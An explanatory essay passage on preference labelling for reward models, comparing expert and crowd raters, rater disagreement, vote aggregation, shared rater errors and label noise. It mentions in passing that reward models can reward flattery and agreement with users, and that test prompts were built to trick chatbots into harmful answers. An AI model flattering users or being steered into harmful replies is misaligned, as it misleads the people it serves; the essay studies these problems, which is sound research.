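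The tools matter most when an answer can be looked up. When people relabelled gold pairs without AI tools, they matched the original label on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. If the original labels are correct, one checked label on an objective question is worth 2.6 unaided ones by the exchange rate. The true figure is probably higher, because people who don't look up a fact tend to make the same mistake about it.

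None of this shows that a developer should hire experts. Skywork's annotators were trained for the task, but the team says that judging some pairs required specialist knowledge. For those pairs, it used AI models with tools instead of paying specialists. It also found AI models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators on maths and coding.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is closer to an expert dataset. It contains about 40,000 comparisons, and annotators with relevant backgrounds labeled the parts on science, programming and languages other than English. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on this dataset and others on two collections of Chatbot Arena votes, which allows a rough comparison between specialist and crowd labels.

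| Training labels | Predicting Arena votes | Checkable answers | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Arena, 55,000 votes | 67.1 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 61.7 |

Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 score clearly higher on average than those trained on Arena votes. They have no clear advantage in the "checkable answers" column, which covers questions with known solutions, or on JudgeBench, which also tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Their lead is large on RM-Bench, which includes cases where the worse answer has the more attractive style. Arena voters seem to have trained their reward models to favour good presentation, while NVIDIA's annotators seem to have been better at looking past it. The prompts and answers also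 differ between the datasets, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

The highest-scoring public collection, a mixture from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 69.4, and all the collections combined scored 68.9. Skywork's curated data scored far higher than either, which suggests that checking labels matters more than choosing among existing sources.

### How much of the gain is real?

A sceptic could object that Skywork's reward models learned the preferences of the people and AI models that write benchmarks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most benchmark labels come from AI models or automatic methods. GPT-4, for example, supplied ratings for one of the seven benchmarks, and GPT-4o was one of the judges that helped label Skywork's training data. A reward model could score higher on that benchmark by copying a preference that GPT-4 and GPT-4o share.

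Shared taste can't explain everything, though. On questions with known solutions, Skywork's model scored 83.4, against 64.4 for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. On Arena votes, which come from people, it scored 77.3 against 64.2. Experts in the original Arena study agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of comparisons, so the reward model predicts single votes about as well as an expert does. The team removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search later found no further cases, which makes overlap between training and test data a less likely explanation for the surprisingly high Arena score.

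The contribution of the human labels is less clear. When the team had its AI judges vote on the benchmarks, they averaged 86.0, slightly above the reward model's 85.8, and they beat all of Skywork's reward models on the two tests of correctness. Much of the reward model's ability may therefore have come from the judges. Yet after eight rounds, AI filtering without human guidance had stalled at 74 to 75, while the guided process had reached 83. Plausibly, most of the knowledge came from the AI models, and the human labels guided how they applied it. The careful labels were valuable because they were used to guide a very large number of cheap AI labels, so Skywork's success is weak support for using a small dataset alone.

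The team also made its task easier by choosing what to label. Annotators prioritized pairs with an objective answer and little controversy, and the team threw out pairs they couldn't decide on. Annotators followed a written guideline for each pair rather than simply recording their own preference. Liu and colleagues accept that this approach may leave out minority preferences. Their results are strongest for questions that careful people can settle and provide little evidence about those on which experts disagree.

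### Film critics as raters

Recommender researchers, who try to predict taste, have tested real specialists. The standard method, collaborative filtering, predicts how a user will rate a film from the ratings of other users with similar tastes. In *The Wisdom of the Few*, Amatriain, Lathia and colleagues (2009) replaced those other users with professional critics. They used ratings from Rotten Tomatoes and kept only the 169 critics who had each rated at least 250 films. To predict a Netflix user's rating, they gave more weight to critics whose past ratings resembled that user's.

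A usual formula for this sort of prediction is

predicted rating = user's average + Σ s · (critic's rating − critic's average) / Σ s

where s measures how similar a critic is to the user. Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5 stars. A critic with similarity 0.8 rates a film one star above that critic's own average, and a critic with similarity 0.4 rates it half a star below. The weighted average is (0.8 − 0.2)/1.2 = 0.5, so the prediction is 4 stars. A critic who is harsh about everything does no harm, because the formula subtracts each critic's average. Nor does the method assume that critics have better taste than anyone else, since each user gets a different mix of them.

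Amatriain and colleagues report that the 169 critics gave accuracy comparable to the standard method's, and that people in a user study preferred the critics' recommendations. In *Using only experts for recommendations*, Linden (2009) stresses that the team did not claim to beat the standard method. He sees the approach mainly as a way to start a new recommender before it has collected many ratings of its own. Ahn and Amatriain (2010) applied the same method to music in *Towards Fully Distributed and Privacy-preserving Recommendations via Expert Collaborative Filtering*.

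A companion paper, *Collaborative Filtering With Adaptive Information Sources* (Lathia, Amatriain and Pujol, 2009), is less encouraging. It compared 1,651 critics, most of whom had rated far fewer films than the 169 critics had, with 9,980 ordinary Netflix users. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.07 stars with the critics and 0.97 with the users. Critics still gave the best predictions for 27% of the people in the test, compared with 48% for other Netflix users and 25% for keen amateurs from the film site Flixster.

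Knowing the best source for each person in advance would have lowered the error to 0.856. That figure is optimistic because the test had only about 2.2 ratings per person, so a source could easily come out best by luck. The team tried eight practical methods that either blended the sources or picked one for each person, and none did better than using only the Netflix users.

The same paper offers better support for small pools when the raters are ordinary people. Lathia and colleagues reduced the Netflix pool to its most active members:

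| Minimum ratings per user | Users in the pool | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,980 | 0.970 |
| 100 | 3,936 | 0.972 |
| 300 | 1,420 | 0.978 |
| 500 | 602 | 0.985 |

Removing 94% of the users raised the error by less than 2%. The remaining 602 had rated many films, and together they supplied at least 300,000 ratings, a fifth of the original total. They predicted other people's tastes better than the 1,651 film critics did, although the critics had supplied only about 152,000 ratings.

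## The case that there is no single right label to recover

The formula for what a budget buys measures each label's distance from a true value. On a third view, many of the questions developers ask raters have no true value. If two competent people apply different standards for a good answer, neither has made an error, and calling the experts biased or the crowd noisy wrongly assumes that a true answer exists. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) traces this view to 2015 work in language processing, which argued that disagreement can come from ambiguity or differing values as well as from mistakes.

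Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses the rater's role to determine when this view applies. Some raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Others give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. A representative group of raters might have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, they are wrong whenever the designers disagree with them. OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors this job, and wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. If raters report on a fact, dissent is probably also a sign of a mistake. But if raters speak for a community or help decide how the model should behave, the result should reflect their dissent.

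Instructions seldom specify which job raters have. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could reasonably have judged this by company policy, public opinion or their own standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement common in the field. Clearer instructions might remove some of the disagreement, so the best evidence for the third view would come from raters who had detailed instructions.

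### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in mental health. They wrote prompts about ten kinds of risk, including suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the prompt described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

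Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of each point on the scale. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each response, and produced 8,640 scores. The "boundaries" factor, which measured how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system, caused the most trouble.

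The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common convention.

| Factor | One psychiatrist's scores | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
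| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Across all factors combined, the figure for one psychiatrist was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters or from error.

Disagreement between raters was widespread in the study by Jafari and colleagues, and only somewhat greater on the most dangerous topics. The average deviation between raters was 0.602 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but it was marginally greater on hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

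### Three clinical outlooks

The psychiatrists differed in a consistent direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of cases and a lower one in 15%. On boundaries, A averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale and C averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4.

Interviews afterwards suggested why. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was generally satisfied if it couldn't. B, whose scores fell between the other two, looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply may lead someone to close the chat and not try again. C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances. Since an AI system can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that a response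 suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, but neither rater considers it middling. A thinks it is fine, and C thinks it lacks something essential. Averaging can also favor one rater's standard only because that rater's scores change more. Suppose adding a reminder raises C's score from 2 to 5 and lowers A's from 4 to 3, because A finds it off-putting. The average rises from 3 to 4, so a system trained on averages would learn to add the reminder.

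Adding more psychiatrists would not change this. The standard formula connecting the table's two columns gives an ICC of about 0.77 for the average of nine psychiatrists, which counts as excellent. A different nine from the same profession would produce similar averages, but those averages might still not match any individual psychiatrist's judgement.

### How far the psychiatrists' scores reach

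Each outlook was represented by only one psychiatrist, so it is hard to separate clinical philosophy from personal habit. All three trained in the United States. Each scored every response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have given the same response a different score, and some of the 73% may be ordinary noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) has the same problem with a hate-speech dataset that has three annotators per post, where a two-to-one split could reflect a different standard or a misreading.

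The account of C's outlook is also unclear. The paper says that 5 is the best score on every factor, but later treats C's high scores on the two harm factors (4.73 and 4.78) as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 meant least harm, C was the strictest about disclaimers and the least worried about harm.

The prompts were synthetic, and the psychiatrists saw single replies instead of conversations. Jafari and colleagues did not train a reward model on the scores, and the psychiatrists might have disagreed less if they had compared replies. The study's version of the ICC counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but that difference cancels out when each psychiatrist compares two replies. On boundaries, C gave so many 2s that about 85% of pairs would have been ties for C, leaving A and B to decide most of them. But strictness can't explain all the disagreement, because empathy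 and boundaries scores were strongly correlated for B (0.90), less so for A (0.40) and hardly at all for C (0.05).

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that experts can disagree despite shared training, a detailed rubric and a calibration session, but not how common such disagreement is.

### Clinicians who mostly agreed

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found much better agreement on similar material. They collected Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice and had GPT-5.6 reply in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies for the presence and strength of nine behaviours.

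The team grouped the behaviours into three factors: "Soothe" (comforting the writer), "Reframe" (offering another view of the situation) and "Endorse" (agreeing with the writer's account of what happened and who was in the wrong). Agreement, measured by a kappa statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. The Endorse figure is imprecise because there were so few replies (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64).

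The questions probably explain much of the contrast with the psychiatrists. Whether a reply offers another interpretation is nearly a factual question, while whether it sets adequate boundaries depends on what one thinks AI systems should do. Developers may therefore be able to reduce disagreement by asking raters what a response does instead of how good it is, but someone still has to decide which behaviours are desirable. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing a user's view can be right, for instance when someone has treated the user unfairly.

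They also asked 94 American adults without clinical training to rate the replies. Both trained raters had marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 of these (60%). The lay raters found the three styles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. But across 8,930 replies scored by two AI judges, the friend style endorsed more and reframed less than the default, and the therapist style did the opposite. A reward model trained on the lay helpfulness ratings would learn almost nothing about these differences.

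Missing an endorsement is an error, and several raters may make the same one. But a rater who finds the friend as helpful as the therapist isn't obviously wrong, because the trained raters never said which reply was better and the study didn't track what happened to users. Even if trained raters report what a reply contains more accurately than lay people do, they don't necessarily have more authority over what people should want from it.

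### What a reward model learns from a divided group

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when developers pool labels from raters with different standards, the fitted reward model's scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater had.

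The result holds because Bradley–Terry training adjusts each answer's score until the average win rate the scores predict for it matches its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest average win rate in the data gets the highest score. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

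Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and none of them makes a mistake.

| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The reward model ranks Y first, although 60% of raters prefer X to Y. It scores Y 0.31 higher than X, which implies that 58% prefer Y to X. If the developer removes Z, the model scores X 0.41 higher than Y, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

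The order depends on how often Z appears. If developers draw X and Y equally often for comparisons, Y comes first only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This effect remains even with unlimited labels.

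Near-duplicates have a similar effect, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. If X appears in four wordings that raters find equally good, each wins 54% of its comparisons and Y wins 52%, so X moves ahead of Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the developer then has to decide which answers count as close.

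A developer who takes a majority vote on each pair before training also changes the outcome. X then comes first because it wins both of its votes, while Y wins one and Z none. X also wins if slightly more than a third of the raters who support it falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, because Y's average win rate then falls below X's 0.6.

Ranking Y first isn't necessarily bad, because everyone ranks Y first or second, whereas 40% put X last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and report the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the complaint with three equal groups of readers. One strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones and the third slightly prefers medium. Long and short summaries give more satisfaction on average, but medium ones get the highest score. Their readers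 choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, and the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. It would win 67% if everyone always chose the summary they liked better.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and makes the answer 1 point worse for everyone else. Including it gives users an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of them would choose the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such labels alone.

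They also prove that if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to the value of every answer, the fitted scores normally rank answers by average value. Treating disagreement as noise is then harmless, which helps the case for crowds. It causes trouble when people differ more about some answers than others, as the psychiatrists did about disclaimers.

### Keeping the disagreement

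Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, A wins only 64%. A wide spread marks an answer that some raters like much more than others.

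The team tried this on Anthropic's conversations, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained the reward models without including which instruction each rater had followed. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with a safe and a harmful reply. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of the prompts. A version that predicted a range of scores did worse (32.1%) when the team used its average score, but better (13.4%) when they used the bottom 1% of the range. Using the bottom 1% gave 66.2% accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

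This is encouraging for safety, but the team didn't train a chatbot on the scores, and the conflict came from two known sets of instructions, not from raters' own values. Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range also gives the standard that rates it lowest something close to a veto. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but less sense for a useful answer that a few people dislike.

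Another approach is to fit several reward functions. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the reward model to individual users. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for systems that cannot serve one group better without serving another worse. For simulated robots, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four scoring components and mixes them according to the movement being judged. It had the best average in each of three sets of tasks, though it wasn't best on every task. It doesn't account for who the rater was, so it still gives each movement one compromise score.

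Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. As Coyne describes it, the system predicts how each annotator in the dataset would label a new item, and the developer decides which people or groups sit on the jury and in what proportions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a small reward model to each annotator from 20 comparisons, puts 30 annotators on a jury and selects an answer with a voting rule. The researchers simulated the annotators from hand-written profiles, so the experiment demonstrates the procedure but can't show that 20 comparisons capture a real person's standards.

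All the methods that model individuals or known groups need records of who gave each label, which public datasets often lack. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not use two well-known datasets for its comparison of expert and crowd judgements of the same items. In PRISM, no two people had rated the same item, and HelpSteer2 had only combined scores, with no record of who gave them. A third dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts.

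### A system still has to give one answer

A practical objection to the third view is that a chatbot's reply has to either include a reminder that it comes from an AI or leave it out, even when people disagree about which is better. Shirali and colleagues point out that a system needs a single policy when the user's type is unknown, and that a single policy may be preferable even when the type is known if the question concerns truth or safety. Jafari and colleagues note that a crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits its callers, but nobody can know whether a general chatbot's next user will be curious or in danger. They suggest responding more cautiously, or calling in a human, when experts disagree most.

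If there has to be one policy, Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average benefit across types of user. Anonymous comparisons can't identify that policy, but knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Suppose a pair of answers splits raters 50–50. The raters may all be indifferent, or they may form two firm camps, and one label per person can't distinguish these cases. If each rater also judges a similar pair, members of the camps will tend to repeat their choice and indifferent raters won't. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Recording which labels came from the same rater takes developers very little effort, so this is probably the easiest remedy to adopt.

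These methods also can't distinguish a difference in values from a misunderstanding. If raters disagree about a safe drug dose, a system that preserves both opinions will include a mistaken one.

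## When rater errors cancel and when they are shared

When a question has a right answer, such as what dose of a drug is safe, the case for using crowd labels depends on raters' errors cancelling out. Errors cancel reliably when they are independent, aren't skewed in one direction, and affect every quality of an answer about equally. Even if only the last condition fails, a reward model can rank answers in the wrong order.

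### Noise that affects facts more than style

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of the points its qualities add. A correct fact adds 1.39, so 80% of people prefer an answer that gets it right to an otherwise identical one that gets it wrong. Good style adds 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% preference. A plain, correct answer should then score about 0.7 more than a polished, wrong one.

Raters can see style at a glance, but checking a fact takes time or knowledge. Suppose they judge the facts properly in only one factual pair in five and guess at random in the rest. Half of those guesses flip the judgement they would otherwise have made, so 40% of judgements about facts are flipped and none about style. By the uniform-flip formula, the share of raters who pick the correct answer falls from 80% to 56%, and the reward learned for correctness falls to 0.24. The reward for style stays at 0.69,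 so the reward model scores the polished, wrong answer 0.45 higher than the plain, correct one.

| Facts flipped | Style flipped | Learned worth of the fact | Learned worth of style | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.39 | 0.69 | Plain and correct |
| 20% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.69 | Plain and correct |
| 40% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.69 | Polished and wrong |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.13 | Plain and correct |

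If raters judge style perfectly but flip more than about 22% of their judgements about facts, the order of the two values reverses. If they flip 40% of both kinds of judgement, both values shrink but stay in the same order. The experiments with deliberately spoiled labels mostly spread errors evenly over the data, so they did not test this problem.

Buying more labels doesn't help, and majority votes make matters worse. If eleven raters judge each pair and the developer trains on the majority's choice, the value the reward model learns for the fact rises to 0.66, but the value it learns for style rises to 1.97.

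The example so far uses pairs that differ in only one quality. If raters instead compare the plain, correct answer with the polished, wrong one, the four in five who can't check the fact can judge only by style, and two-thirds of them choose the polished answer. Among the one in five who can check, two-thirds choose the correct answer. Overall, 60% of raters choose the wrong answer. Raters who can't check the fact guess randomly when the answers differ only in correctness, but here they tend to make the same error.

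Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give a general formula for noise that varies between items. They write it for labels that rate single answers:

average loss on an item = (1 − ρ) × loss against the true label + ρ × loss against a wrong label

Here ρ is the chance of a wrong label on that item. Training lowers the whole sum, so where ρ is high, much of what the reward model learns is the raters' mistakes.

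### Lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models favour some surface features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Long answers may also contain more information, so counting how often they win would not isolate the effect of length. The study therefore used a language model to rewrite an answer with more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels most of the side effects of rewriting.

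The team made 100 such pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. The team then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. Across all five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For the reward models, the conflict rate was above 50% on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% on list formatting.

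The team also measured how strongly preferences correlated with the amount of each feature. The average correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked the features that raised the model's scores. List formatting was an exception, because people chose lists about as often as the reward models did.

To see where the models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In a Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to bonuses of 0.64 and 0.18. The bonus for a list is nearly as large as the value of good style in the example above.

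These shares don't prove that the raters made mistakes. Someone who knows a subject tends to use its technical terms, so a rater who always picks the more accurate answer will often pick the one with more jargon. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it may learn to reward the jargon instead of the accuracy. Part of the bias can therefore arise in the model even if every label is right. The training labels slightly favour jargon, but people choose differently when jargon is the main difference between two answers, which fits this explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different people made the two sets of judgements and jargon is easier to notice when little else differs.

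A partial repair also suggests that much of the problem lies in what the model infers. The team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the result. The conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% without new human labels for the altered pairs. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, because the reward models had not overvalued those features to begin with. (Whether training against a reward model makes a chatbot flatter its users is a separate question.)

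The 39.4% figure probably includes some noise from the human raters. People chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, and when opinion is so evenly divided, a different set of three raters could easily produce a different majority. The test also covered only single questions in English.

### How many public labels are wrong?

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of bad labels in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (38.97%) in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowd judgements about helpful and harmless answers. It also flagged 47.77% of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

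A flag shows only that a label is hard to predict. The rater may have misread the question, the two answers may be equally good, or the rater may have a minority taste. Pan and colleagues call the flagged samples only potentially noisy. The estimates for the first two datasets therefore don't show that their labels are little better than coin tosses, which is what the estimates would mean if taken literally.

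The format of the data may also inflate the figures. The three datasets with low estimates contain numerical ratings, whereas HH-RLHF records only which of two answers won. An answer that lost to an excellent one may be better than an answer that beat a terrible one. If a program treats winners as good and losers as bad, it could flag both labels as errors even though both comparisons were right.

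In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) counted how many of eight highly rated reward models agreed with each label in HH-RLHF, then checked some of the suspicious labels by hand. For 7.11% of the labels, none of the models agreed, and for another 18.66%, only one to three did. In one case that all eight rejected, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One reply suggested a bed and toys, and the other suggested asking the dog. The original rater preferred the second reply.

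Three people then reviewed 40 pairs from each level of agreement, and could also call both answers good or both bad. Yeh and colleagues looked for the cause in cases where no reward model had agreed with the original label and the reviewers opposed it too. They attributed 64% of these cases to plain mislabelling, 18% to both answers being harmful, false or irrelevant, and the remaining 18% to subjective questions or different standards.

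Even if the 64% error rate held for every label that all eight models rejected, those mistakes would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The labels that one to three models agreed with probably contain more mistakes, but the total could still be far below 38.97%. The hand-checked sample was also small. The dataset contains many real mistakes, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

These methods are weakest against shared errors. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters choose the polished but wrong answer, a reward model trained on their labels also scores that answer higher. A program that looks for surprising labels would flag those from the 40% of raters who chose the correct answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of their own cleaning method, which relies on correct labels fitting the general pattern better than wrong ones. A committee of reward models helps only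 if its members don't all have the same bias, such as favoring jargon.

### Strain across a workforce

A shared error can also come from raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful conditions or distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. They predict that strained raters would favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, mainly in conversations about loss, loneliness or crisis.

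This hypothesis is untested. Reports of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people view violent or abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain has affected a particular model. They suggest strain could affect a model if workers carry it over from moderation to preference labelling, or if the conversations they compare are themselves distressing.

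Even a small effect could matter. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points. On an evenly balanced pair, this raises the answer's score by 0.12.

Shared conditions would also make the effect harder to detect. If people in a group tend to err together, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that they are worth:

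effective raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Here N is the total number of raters, n is the size of each group and c is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater gives one label, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 7 points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 were independent, so a 3-point difference from another workforce could easily be due to chance. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters.

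Checking inter-rater agreement would not reveal the problem either. Suppose unstrained raters split evenly between two answers, so that two raters agree half the time. If strain makes each rater choose the comforting answer 65% of the time, two raters agree 54.5% of the time, and a manager who watched only agreement would think that quality had improved.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating answers grows as they see more distressing material. If preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, instructions and the models being compared, they would count that against the hypothesis. A company with the right records could test this, but those records are private. Outsiders can look for an unusually comforting style in released models, although a company may have chosen that style deliberately.

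### Wrong assumptions about raters

Reward learning always assumes something about how people make choices. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training, for example, has no separate error rate for facts. A developer who knew that raters flip 40% of judgements about facts could reverse the flip formula:

true share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

For the observed share of 56%, this gives (0.56 − 0.40)/0.20, or 80%, which restores the fact's worth of 1.39. The table shows the results if the developer assumes a different flip rate.

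| Assumed flip rate | Inferred share for the correct answer | Inferred worth of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 35% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 40% (true) | 80% | 1.39 |
| 42% | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 44% | 100% | No limit |

The estimate becomes more accurate as the assumed flip rate rises toward the true rate. An assumed rate of 35% is already enough to rank the fact above style. But overestimating the rate by four points makes the inferred worth infinite, so a cautious developer would prefer to guess too low.

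Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same question for demonstrations, where a system watches people act and infers what they want. They first showed that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, the inferred reward can be very wrong even when a person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to what the system assumes in every situation.

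In the proof, a person behaves as assumed, except that they are unusually drawn to exactly the actions the system observes. The system treats this attraction as evidence about the person's goals. Hong and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

Their second result puts a limit on the damage:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

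KL is the measure of distance between distributions also used in the penalty on the policy. The constant c depends on how people's choices respond to changes in their goals. The limit requires those responses to be regular, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. When this holds, halving the error in the assumptions about people halves the limit on the squared reward error.

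The team tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control over events, then with ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. A system that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong target from these crashes. The estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the team made the assumed player more like the real ones.

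The experiment suggests that understanding raters is worth the effort, but the system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the team built its accurate model of the players from their recorded games. A developer comparing long chatbot answers has far more to infer and usually has no similar record of how raters go wrong.

### Can a model see past its teachers' mistakes?

A capable language model may already contain facts that its raters get wrong. If so, their labels might only have to show what kind of answer people want, and the facts could come from the model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with language models instead of people providing the labels.

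They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. A larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, the team trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which served as a ceiling. It measured success by how much of the distance from the teacher to the ceiling the student covered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

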